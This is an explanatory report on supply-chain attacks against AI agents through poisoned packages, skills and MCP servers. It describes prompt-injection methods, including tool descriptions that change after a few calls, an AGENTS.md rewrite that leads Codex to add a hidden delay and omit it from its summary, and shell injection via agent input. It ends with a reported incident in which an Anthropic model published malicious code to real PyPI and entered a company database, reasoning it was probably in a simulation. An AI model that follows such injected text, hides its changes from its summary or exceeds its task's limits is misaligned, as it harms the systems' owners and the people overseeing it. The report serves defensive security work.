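Microsoft's agent-framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents, with nearly 200,000 downloads a month. On November 17, attackers published a malicious version, 1.26.1, on PyPI. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, but the attackers could still publish. Two minutes later, they uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes.

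Both versions used the same `.pth` trick as the LiteLLM attack and also installed Microsoft's genuine code, so a developer's agent kept working normally. The malware searched environment variables, credential files and the environments of up to 300 other processes. It also requested temporary tokens, which cloud providers can issue to a machine or build job they recognize so that developers don't need to store a password there. Both versions requested these tokens from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the second also requested them from GitHub's build service. Nobody has confirmed whether any of these requests succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*.

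Far fewer people installed this malware than the LiteLLM releases. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual 6,900 a day. The same rate over the full 39 minutes gives just under 190, and even that assumes everyone downloaded the newest version. The faster response helped, but LiteLLM is also several hundred times more popular.

Microsoft has said little about the cause. It told The Register that it had made some repositories private while reviewing them and was taking steps to protect customers, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026). At the end of November, the company still couldn't say when it would reopen the framework's source repository, as ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports. Researchers suspect that someone hijacked a publishing account. The durabletask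 attack in May makes this plausible, but the public advisory doesn't link the November attack to any known campaign, according to ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales*.

### Which controls would have stopped these attacks?

| Control | LiteLLM, March | Microsoft, November | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with checksums | Stops it | Stops it | Someone may update the file at the wrong moment |
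| Three-day cooldown | Stops it | Stops it | Delays urgent fixes |
| Internal mirror | Stops it if someone approves each version | Same | An automatic mirror copies the malware |
| Trusted publishing | Removes the stored token | Unknown, since the cause is unknown | An attacker may control the build process |
| Disposable build machines | Remove the background service | Little effect | The theft takes seconds |
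| Short-lived credentials | Limit later use | Limit later use | Malware can request new ones |
| Outbound network limits | Block the upload of stolen data | Same | Attackers can use permitted services |

A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, with a checksum for each. The installer rejects any file whose contents don't match. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected by the March attack because the developers had fixed the versions inside it. In November, anyone who already had a lock file would have kept installing version 1.26.0. But if a developer created or updated the file during those 39 minutes, the tool would have recorded the malicious version as the correct one. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* reported that lock files wouldn't have helped, because the malicious versions came from the real publisher,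 but this is true only in the second case.

A version number without a checksum gives less protection. Build scripts on GitHub often refer to a component by its tag, a label that the component's owners can move. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's main GitHub component, so even a pipeline that requested an older, trusted version could receive the malware. PyPI recommends referring to the exact commit, whose identifier nobody can reassign. Docker labels such as "latest" can also be moved, and in October that label pointed to the malicious LiteLLM image for more than two and a half hours.

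Lock files also cover only the installations that use them. A lock file in McMahon's project wouldn't have controlled a plug-in that chose its packages separately. LiteLLM's developers pinned the versions in their Docker image, but their build script installed the newest version of Trivy.

### Cooldowns and urgent patches

A dependency cooldown makes the installer ignore any version published within the last few days. PyPI suggests three days as an example. The malicious LiteLLM and agent-framework versions were all online for much less time than that, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked them. A cooldown also protects developers installing a package for the first time, who have no lock file yet.

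A cooldown works only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. If everyone waited three days, nobody would discover malware through a crash on the first afternoon, as McMahon did with the March release. The later attacks suggest that this is less of a problem, because security companies scan new uploads without waiting for a victim. Several detected the October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, and three caught the November versions. Scanners can still miss well-hidden code, so a cooldown reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

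More seriously, a cooldown also delays security fixes. Attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys about 20 hours after the advisory appeared. If a fixed version had come out with the advisory, a three-day cooldown would have left a server exposed for about two days after that first attack.

LiteLLM's history shows the same conflict. In March, its developers told users to stay on a safe version such as 1.82.6, which was free of malware but had an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys. LiteLLM later disclosed the flaw as CVE-2026-42208 and fixed it in version 1.83.7. A company that followed the March advice and stayed on 1.82.6 would have avoided the malware but remained open to attack through the SQL injection flaw.

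Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose package updates automatically, ignore cooldowns for security updates by default. Developers can also override the cooldown manually for one installation. This is a sensible compromise, because the exception can cover a single version that fixes a published flaw while every other new release waits. However, the automatic exception depends on a published advisory, so a fix that the package's maintainers release without one will still wait.

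Companies should set a definite waiting period before installing new releases, because otherwise caution can lead them to neglect updates. FutureSearch, where McMahon found the March malware, later admitted that staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM had become a habit. When a billing problem appeared, FutureSearch discovered that LiteLLM had fixed the bug three weeks before FutureSearch's deployment, but FutureSearch had chosen an older version.

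LiteLLM plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry first, because AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an attack. Organizations with access would have time to update before the details became public, but everyone else would get the fix later. The plan depends on keeping attackers out of the registry.

An internal mirror lets a company apply the same policy to all its projects. Developers install packages from the company's own server, which offers only approved versions. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended this to Help Net Security after the November attack. The approval step provides the protection, since a mirror that automatically copies every new release would also have copied the malware and could have kept serving it after PyPI removed the original. If the mirror keeps good records, the security team can also check after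 an attack which machines downloaded the bad version.

### Trusted publishing

A company that only installs packages cannot turn on trusted publishing, because it is a control for the people who release them. It would probably have prevented the March attack as it happened, because the scanner would have had no permanent PyPI token to expose. Attackers also used a stolen permanent token to upload malicious versions of the pantheon-agents package, according to Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h*.

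An attacker inside the build process can get around trusted publishing. Microsoft's *Mini Shai Hulud compromised antv npm packages enable CI/CD credential theft* (2026) describes how malware in the May wave exchanged build jobs' identity tokens for permission to publish on npm. If LiteLLM had used trusted publishing in March, the poisoned Trivy could have tried the same thing, provided it ran in a job with publishing rights. Developers should run scanners and tests in a separate job that cannot publish.

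The October attack on LiteLLM is harder to defend against because the attacker controlled the real release process. The token from trusted publishing and the signature on the container image were both valid. A signature proves which process built a file, but a compromised process can still produce a correctly signed one. The one visible clue was in the container image's build record, which listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, but an automatic check of the exact repository name would have caught it.

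Requiring a second person to approve each release didn't help either, because the attacker had two engineers' tokens. The earlier rule, which tied approval to a particular laptop, would have been harder to defeat with stolen tokens alone. But the attacker also had the owner's access to every repository, so they might have found another way.

### Limiting what the malware can take

Some malicious packages will get through, so it matters what they can reach. A disposable build machine is deleted after one job. In March, deleting the machine would have removed the background service that the malware in LiteLLM installed. It would have achieved little against the November malware, which installed no such service and sent everything it found in a single request. A fresh machine still contains fewer credentials than a developer's laptop, which may hold years of saved logins. But an agent in production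 usually runs for weeks and needs its credentials the whole time.

Short-lived credentials reduce the value of stolen data. According to the security company Wiz, the October attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after taking them. Credentials that expired within an hour, as Paulsen recommends, would have been useless by then. An attacker who automated this step could still use them before they expired.

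The November malware also tried to obtain new tokens from the infected machine. Paulsen says that a build system that can do this "is itself a credential". Replacing every stored password would not remove this ability, and StepSecurity warns that it would not cancel tokens the provider had already issued. After such an attack, a company also has to review what each machine and build job may request. For example, a build job that only runs tests doesn't need a token that can open the company's password store.

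Outbound network limits stop a program from contacting any address that isn't on an approved list. They would have blocked the upload of stolen data in both cases, because neither destination would normally be on a company's list. The March malware sent the data to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's, and the November malware sent it to a public service for testing web requests.

Attackers can get around such a list by using a service the company already permits. When the malicious Trivy components couldn't reach the attackers' server, the components tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the stolen data there. A malicious package in June also sent its data to a GitHub repository, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026). Most build systems need GitHub, so blocking it altogether is rarely practical.

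Outbound limits are harder to apply to agents, because an agent that researches topics on the web may need to visit sites that nobody can list in advance. Its developers can run the web browser in a separate sandbox without credentials, and let the main process, which holds the credentials, contact only the services it needs. For the support assistant, these would be the model provider, the mail server and the customer database. A poisoned package in the main process could still read all three credentials, but it would have difficulty sending them to the attacker. The mail server remains a possible route, because the assistant has to email strangers.

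## What changes when the dependency is a tool server or a skill?

A company that controls its package versions can still bring third-party material into an agent through skills and MCP servers. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. An MCP server offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. It can run on the user's machine or the publisher's.

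A skill or tool description can do harm because a model reads it, whereas a malicious code package has to be run. The publisher of a remote server can also change the server's behavior without the user installing anything.

### Instructions in place of code

A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. The agent normally sees only the skill's name and short description, and it loads the rest into its context when a task seems to need it. The developers of the support assistant might install a skill for product returns, with instructions to look up the order, check the deadline and run a script that creates a shipping label.

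A dishonest author could add a step telling the assistant to upload the order to an outside address for "validation". *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a spreadsheet. Such a skill needs no malicious code, because the assistant uploads the data with its own tools.

An MCP server also puts text into the agent's context. When an agent connects, the server returns descriptions of its tools, and the framework passes them to the model. The publisher can therefore influence the model before it calls any tool. A local server is an installed program, so the controls from the previous section apply. For a remote server, the user's machine stores little more than an address.

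In August 2026, an attacker used this freedom to hide from reviewers. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a remote server that offered text formatting and summarizing. The server counted each client's tool calls, and after the third it replaced its harmless descriptions with instructions to look for login keys and cloud credentials and hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried each of the two tools once would have seen only the harmless descriptions.

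Within 74 minutes, the attacker submitted 23 requests to add the server or related files to public projects. When Fogel, of Pillar Security, checked, no project had accepted any of them through GitHub's normal process. The case shows that attackers use the technique, but not that it has had many victims.

### Honest mistakes in ClawHub skills

ClawHub is a large public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) examines all 48,682 skills that the registry held in March. Only 44.3% contained any executable code.

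The researchers looked for accidental flaws and left malicious skills to other studies. In their threat model, the victim has installed a skill by an honest author and runs it through an agent that can execute commands. The attacker wants to run code or read credentials on the victim's machine, but controls only something the agent will read, such as an email or web page. The attacker can study the skill's published code but can't change the skill, the registry, the user's request or the model.

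Automatic tools first flagged every skill that might have a problem. One researcher then reviewed all 3,428 cases from the four main detectors, and a second independently checked a sample of 150 from each detector. The review took about two person-months.

| Possible problem | Skills flagged | Skills confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency with a known flaw that agent input can reach | 1,555 | 47 |
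| Flaw in the skill's own code | 848 | 315 |
| Command in SKILL.md that downloads a script and runs it | 727 | 445 |
| Credential printed where the model can read it | 433 | 22 |

The two reviewers agreed almost perfectly except about flaws in the skills' own code, where their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They mostly disagreed about whether the agent or the person running it sets a particular environment variable. The count of 315 is therefore less certain than the other counts, although the reviewers agreed on every exploitable skill in the sample.

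Most skills declare no dependencies. Of the 3,128 skills whose exact dependency versions could be determined, 49.6% used at least one version with a known CVE. In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one such flaw was already public when the author published the skill. These flaws had been public for a median of 676 days by then, and a fixed version almost always existed.

Most vulnerable npm dependencies looked safe when developers adopted them, whereas skill authors often copy old lists of packages. Five authors published lists of everything installed on their computers, and these lists accounted for 85.8% of the exact Python version requirements that pointed to a vulnerable release. One list appeared in 40 skills.

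The 78.3% figure partly depends on how the scanner works. When an author names a package without a version, the scanner picks one, which may not be the one a user would get. If only versions that authors specified are counted, 57.1% of the affected skills were vulnerable at publication.

Skill authors rarely fixed the flagged vulnerabilities. After six months, 88.7% of the flagged skill-vulnerability pairs were still present, and authors had removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7%. In that time, authors had released new versions of more than half of the affected skills.

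Few of these dependencies were exploitable, however. About three-quarters of the flagged combinations involved packages that the skill never loaded in normal use. Agent input could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 affected skills (3.0%), and only five of those 47 had a type of flaw that the researchers considered relevant to agents, such as one that lets an attacker run code.

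Flaws in the skills' own code were much easier to exploit. One skill sends excerpts from an e-book to a language model, asks it for a Python function that finds the chapters, and runs whatever the model returns. An attacker could hide an instruction in the book so that the model adds harmful code to the function.

In sandbox tests, Li and colleagues exploited 21 of 22 flaws in skills' own code but none of the 14 vulnerable dependencies they tried. They chose these cases by hand, so the exact rates mean little, but the difference is large. A company that vets skills only with a dependency scanner will miss exploitable flaws in the skills' own code and spend most of its time on alerts that don't matter.

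### Why the agent's shell was the weak point

The researchers then tested whether a working agent would deliver an attack. They gave an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini a random sample of 200 skills that their tools had flagged for code flaws. They planted a harmless test command in the content that the agent read and, in some trials, an instruction to pass the command on unchanged.

The agent ran the planted command with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). In most of these cases, the skill's code was not involved. The command reached a flaw in the skill in only 10 cases (5.0% of the sample).

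The agent ran its commands through a shell, the program that interprets a typed command line and starts other programs. A shell gives some characters a special meaning, and one notation makes it run a second command first and insert that command's output into the original line.

A travel skill's instructions might contain a command that takes a city name. If an attacker sends a travel request with another command embedded in the city name, the model copies it into the command line. The shell runs the attacker's command while preparing the line, before the travel skill starts, so even careful input checks in the skill would make no difference. The manual review found no exploitable flaw in 56 of the 97 skills.

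This is the same mistake as in LangGraph's database code, where developers pasted outside text into a command. The fix is similar too. The framework can pass the program's name and each argument separately, without a shell, so that a command embedded in the city name is treated as part of the name instead of being run.

Li and colleagues repeated the 97 successful attacks both with a shell, where 92 worked again, and with separate arguments, where only 10 did. All 10 involved skills with a confirmed flaw. Coding agents need a shell for much of their other work, but a framework could still run a skill's documented commands without one.

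The 48.5% is probably too high for current agents, since gpt-4o-mini was already a small model when OpenAI released it in 2024. It tended to rewrite city names, which gave some accidental protection, but it copied web addresses and dates exactly. In a pilot test, the larger gpt-4o refused values that were obviously code, even when the planted text told it to pass them on, so a better model would block more of the crude attempts. It would have more trouble with values that look like the input the skill expects, and the shell would treat those values the same way whichever model supplied them.

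The percentage also covers only the skills that the tools had flagged, less than 2% of the registry. But the attack through the shell requires no flaw in the skill, so many unflagged skills that take outside text may also be exposed.

### Skills that turned malicious later

Honest skill authors often tell the agent to download a script and run it immediately, so a malicious skill that does the same doesn't look unusual. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 ClawHub skills have this or another risky installation command in SKILL.md, compared with about 40 that have one in a separate installation script. Agent frameworks don't run the installation script automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md every time it uses the skill.

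Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who exploited this in July 2026 by copying the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organization with a similar name. The copies appeared on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 5 | The copied skills appear on skills.sh with harmless text |
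| July 11 | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions, and the skills reach eighth place on the daily trending list |
| July 13 | The attacker uploads a related package to PyPI, and researchers detect it in under two hours |
| July 20 | The attacker tries PyPI again, and researchers detect the package within an hour |
| August 1 | Zenity finds the skills, which are still trending |
| August 2 | Vercel and GitHub remove them |

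The malicious command was in a separate setup document, which the main skill file told the agent to open if Paperclip wasn't installed. The document described the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported version and warned against using the real one. An agent that followed these instructions downloaded a program that searched for more than 100 types of credential file and sent their contents to the attacker.

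The registry's counter showed over 1.7 million installations for the whole group of skills. That total includes repeated installations, counts each skill separately although people often installed them as a set, and covers several days when the text was still clean, so it doesn't measure the number of victims. Zenity doesn't know how many people lost credentials. Removing the skills from the registry left existing copies in place, and users have to delete those copies themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

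The same attacker's malicious skills lasted three weeks on skills.sh, while its PyPI packages lasted less than two hours. Several companies scan new PyPI packages within minutes, as the attacks on LiteLLM showed. The attacker's PyPI packages also contained the credential stealer itself, whereas the skills contained only a short installation command in a secondary document.

Attackers have used the same tactic with MCP servers. The publisher of postmark-mcp, a counterfeit of an email-sending tool, released fifteen clean versions and then added one line that leaked data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Fogel says the update secretly copied outgoing emails.

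OX Security analyzed 542,207 packages, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Of the skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out, and none ran code on installation. Of the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code on installation.

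These percentages cover only flagged components, and the article doesn't report how many were flagged, so they can't show how common malicious skills are. The 44% may also include harmless skills, since many useful skills have to send data somewhere.

According to OX, 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it saw. Attacks like the one on Paperclip's users may therefore be a minority, though OX could have first seen some servers after they had turned malicious.

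OX and Zenity both sell security products for AI agents, so they benefit when companies worry about this threat. Zenity's account is easier to check because it gives dates, code changes and archived pages. OX's percentages depend on its own judgment of what counts as suspicious.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found no poisoned tool descriptions in a scan of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry. The scanner looked for fixed word patterns and could recover tool definitions from only about a third of the code repositories. Still, the result suggests that crude attacks of this type were rare in the registry in August 2026. Carelessness was more common, and after correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 6.8% of the servers were open to the network without proper access checks.

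### A library that rewrites the agent's instructions

Attackers can also use code packages to target an agent through text. Many coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md, in which developers describe a project's conventions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security researchers built a malicious library and added it to a small project. They then asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reword a greeting.

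When the library ran, it checked whether it was inside Codex and, if so, replaced AGENTS.md with its own instructions. Codex followed them, adding a five-minute delay to the program and leaving the change out of its summary. The instructions also had Codex add a comment with a request that other AI tools not mention the delay when they summarized the code.

OpenAI replied that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. This is largely right, because the library could already run code in the project and so could have changed the program directly. NVIDIA acknowledges that the attack requires this access.

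Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access, where a credential stealer would have had difficulty sending anything out. But the developer expects the agent's code to leave that environment, and the agent's summary describes only the requested change, which makes an unrequested one harder to notice. Reviewers should therefore compare the code with the request and not rely on the summary. NVIDIA also recommends using exact dependency versions and setting an alert for when a program modifies the instruction file.

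### What scanning can establish

Companies can apply four familiar checks to skills and servers, but each shows less than it does for a code package.

| Check | Skill | Remote MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Whether the current files look malicious | Whether the current tool descriptions look malicious |
| Signing | Who released the files, and that nobody has altered them since | Who released the description of the server |
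| Version pinning | That the files match the reviewed copy | That the address and tool descriptions match |
| Publisher check | Who controls the account or domain | Who controls the account or domain |

Skill text is hard to scan for attacks because the same instruction can be necessary in one skill and malicious in another. Yang and colleagues found that one scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending a password-like key to an outside service. That service had issued the key, and the skill was only using it to log in.

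One study tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Scanners with fixed rules did poorly when the attack was written in ordinary language. In one collection of such attacks, Cisco's scanner found 7.5% of the malicious skills with rules alone and 96.8% with a language model added. ClawHub's own rules never blocked a harmless skill in the test but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. ClawHub also uses scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent.

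Traditional antivirus software has the same weakness. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), VirusTotal, which combines dozens of antivirus engines, detected only 21.6% of the malicious skills, though it raised four false alarms on 4,000 harmless ones.

The best scanner Yang and colleagues tested was skill-vetter, a set of instructions for a coding agent. With the open model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of harmless ones. It cost about a tenth of a cent per skill, so a registry could afford to scan every skill.

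False alarms would be a bigger problem than cost. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills, 206 of which ClawHub's automatic review had judged malicious. If that count is right and skill-vetter performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 192 of them and also block about 4,200 harmless skills. Only about one blocked skill in 23 would be malicious. Someone would have to review the blocked skills, or users would learn to ignore the warnings. NVIDIA's scanner already advises against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues checked.

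Scanners seldom agree on which skills to flag, so using several doesn't settle whether a skill is safe. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found that three scanners flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. A single scanner accounted for 81.9% of flagged skills. *Context Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for skills.sh, where five scanners agreed on 33 suspicious skills out of 27,111.

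VirusTotal mainly recognizes known malware in bundled files, while NVIDIA's scanner looks for instructions that give an agent too much power. A registry therefore needs both types of scanner, and it can't assume a skill is safe just because most scanners found nothing.

A scan result also applies only to the text that was scanned. The copied Paperclip skills would have correctly passed a scan on July 5. Registries need to rescan a skill whenever it changes and include every document the skill can open.

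### Signatures and publisher checks

Signing was still a proposal when Koc and colleagues described ClawHub's review process. A signature would show that a skill came from a particular publisher and that nobody had altered it since. It would stop someone from replacing a well-known publisher's files on a download server. It wouldn't have stopped the attacker who imitated Paperclip, because that attacker could have signed their own skills.

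The attacker even used trusted publishing for the second PyPI package. The public source code was harmless, but the build process fetched and published a different file that the attacker had uploaded by hand.

The official MCP registry checks that publishers control the names they use. According to the project's description on pkg.go.dev, a publisher must log in to the matching GitHub account or prove they own the matching web domain. This prevents a stranger from publishing under a company's exact name, but anyone can register a similar one.

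The Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and PyPI and to the marketplaces that reuse its listings, according to the MCP documentation. A remote server may have no package for npm or PyPI to scan. A marketplace can test the server from outside, but it can't confirm which code is running. OX found that 67% of the MCP servers it assessed ran on the publisher's own machines.

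Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub star count and the number of security problems in its code. The most popular tenth of servers did somewhat better than the rest, but 7.5% of them still had a serious finding. Attackers can also build up a skill's popularity before they change it, as happened with the Paperclip copies.

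### Pinning a server that someone else runs

Pinning works well for a skill if every file is pinned. A developer who reviewed the Paperclip copies on July 5 and kept those exact files would have been unaffected by the change on July 11. But pinning doesn't cover anything the skill downloads later. If a reviewed skill includes an instruction to fetch a script from the web, the owner of that address can change the script at any time.

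The user can't pin a remote server's code. Instead, the agent's client, the software that connects to the server, can save a fingerprint of the tool descriptions when the user approves them and ask for approval again if they change. Fogel recommends this, and it would have exposed the Deadbugz server after the third call. When *MCP-38*, a catalog of threats to MCP systems, was published in March 2026, clients didn't warn users about such changes.

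Honest publishers change their servers often, so users who have to approve every rewording might see so many of these warnings that they soon approve everything. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest version, publishers had modified 32.5% of servers' original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Kraishan compared successive versions in the public registry and found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised. In 40.6%, the description or destination changed while the names stayed the same.

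A change of host deserves more attention than a small change in wording, because neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan found that 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, had moved to a different host under the same registry name, though most had probably only changed hosting providers. Clients could accept small wording changes after an automatic scan and require a person's approval for a new host or tool.

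A fingerprint of a tool's description can't show whether the tool still behaves the same way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same test requests to 59 tools from 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different answers even though the servers' versions were pinned. The researchers don't claim that any of these changes were malicious, and a tool's answers can change because it relies on an outside service.

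One proposed safeguard is to record a tool's answers to a set of test requests while the tool is still trusted, then repeat some of those requests later to see whether the answers have changed. Its developers tested it on tools they had deliberately altered, and it reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted data from 15 to 9 out of 16. The method misses any change that the test requests don't trigger. It also can't detect a tool that gives the right answer while secretly copying the data, as postmark-mcp did. Some tools are awkward to test because the test itself has effects. For example, each test of an email tool may send an email.

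For the support assistant, the developers could copy a reviewed skill into their own code repository and reject any skill that downloads further instructions while it runs. If an MCP server's source code is available, they could run their own copy and apply lock files and cooldowns to it. If the server runs only on the publisher's machines, they have to treat it as an outside company that sees everything the assistant sends it and can change its answers at any time. A returns service run this way should receive an order number, not the customer's whole record.

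## What happens when the agent chooses the software to install?

In most of the attacks described so far, a person chose the package, skill or server, or chose something that depended on it. A coding agent can make that choice itself. When a developer asks it to set up a project or add a feature, the agent may pick and install a package before the developer has seen the package's name.

### The pause before installing

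A developer who installs a package by hand usually reads the command before running it, and may notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address. This informal check needs to happen before installation because a package can run code while it is being installed.

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, call the lack of any automatic check at installation the "install gap", and argue that agents make it worse by removing the pause before a person installs something. They didn't test people, so their study can't show how much that pause helps. People make mistakes too. The obsolete package sklearn still gets about 1.7 million downloads a month, which the researchers attribute to developers who want scikit-learn.

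Bagmar and Saraf tested agents by hiding problems in the setup files of Python projects. They asked nine combinations of model and coding tool to install everything, without mentioning security. They counted a problem as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing.

| Hidden problem | How often agents caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling, such as "tranformers" | At least 29 of 30 runs in every combination |
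| Plausible misspelling, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core" | From 2 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the combination |
| Packages from an unknown server on the local machine | All 10 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code; at most 3 of 10 in the others |
| Version with a published vulnerability | None of 270 runs |

Many companies run private package servers, which may be why most agents accepted the unknown one. The models could describe the published vulnerabilities when asked. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 mentioned them in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installing the package. A late warning still helps with a vulnerable version, because the developer can replace it before releasing the program, but a malicious package's code has already run by then.

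The results also depended on the coding tool. Opus 4.8 caught the unknown local server in all 10 runs in Claude Code, which pauses before running a command, but in only 9 of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI, which was set to run commands immediately. But when the server had a public web address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI and in none in Claude Code. A company therefore can't judge how safely an agent installs software just by knowing which model it uses.

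### Package names that models invent

A language model can recommend a package that doesn't exist, because it generates likely text and a name can be likely even if no package has it. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the package names that it invents, and register malicious packages under them. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

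An early experiment suggested that the attack could work. Researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package called huggingface-cli, a name that models had repeatedly hallucinated. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it received 30,000 downloads in three months, though some of those probably came from registry mirrors and security scanners.

The first large study was *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 code samples, and 19.7% of the packages the models recommended didn't exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. They then repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker needs the victim's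 model to make the same mistake, so the names that recur are the useful ones.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others.

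Part of the apparent improvement since 2024 may come from better measurement. Churilov checked the results against the live registries and removed several kinds of false alarm, which lowered the measured rates by about a fifth. One such false alarm can occur when correct Python code refers to a module whose name differs from its package's name. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that earlier methods also counted a language's built-in modules as invented packages, which raised some Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points.

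All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to be registering such names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered as real packages within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

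These studies measured single answers, whereas an agent can look a package up. It also gets an error if it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, but an attacker can remove that error by registering the name. Bagmar and Saraf gave agents a project that used the well-known package Celery without naming it in the documentation, and every model found the right name in every run. The test was easy, but it suggests that agents with registry access invent names less often.

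### The spread of "react-codeshift"

An invented package name can last much longer if someone saves it in instructions for other agents. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces one such name to October 17, 2025, when a developer added 47 AI-written skills to a public GitHub repository. At least two of them included instructions for agents to run "react-codeshift", supposedly a tool for updating old code, but no package with that name existed. The model had apparently combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

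The skills used npx, a command that downloads an npm package if necessary and immediately runs it. npx asks for permission before installing the package, but Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, says that agents and most people simply agree.

The name had spread to 237 repositories by January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered it with an empty package. Nearly all were direct copies of the original, and one user had put it in more than 30 repositories. The figure therefore shows how widely one mistake was copied, not how many people used the skill.

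The npm package react-codeshift had about 74 downloads on the first day, a normal number from mirrors and scanners. Such downloads usually stop after a day, but the package kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skill's instructions. This is plausible, though npm's download counts don't show whether a download came from an agent or a person.

Registering the name react-codeshift prevented an attack but also made the mistake harder to detect. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated audit on the skill registry skills.sh, rated the skill of the same name as safe in April. It described react-codeshift as an official or community-recognized package, although the only package published under that name was Eriksen's placeholder.

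### An agent that published a package

Claude Mythos 5, the model mentioned earlier that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, also exploited an unregistered name. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of this incident and three others in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the PyPI incident, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

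The model read a document saying that one of the target's users regularly installed a Python package with a name nobody had registered on PyPI. The model decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for the user to install it. It spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, and succeeded after finding a disposable email service that PyPI accepted.

Anthropic believes all fifteen systems that ran the package belonged to security companies scanning new uploads. One scanner exposed its login details during the installation, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

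At one point the model reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and "not okay", but then decided it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic now considers this reasoning biased, because the model had strong evidence that the internet was real. In replays of the incident, the model stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded just before its next action to use only the systems named in the task, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. An instruction not to publish anything is therefore weak protection during a long task.

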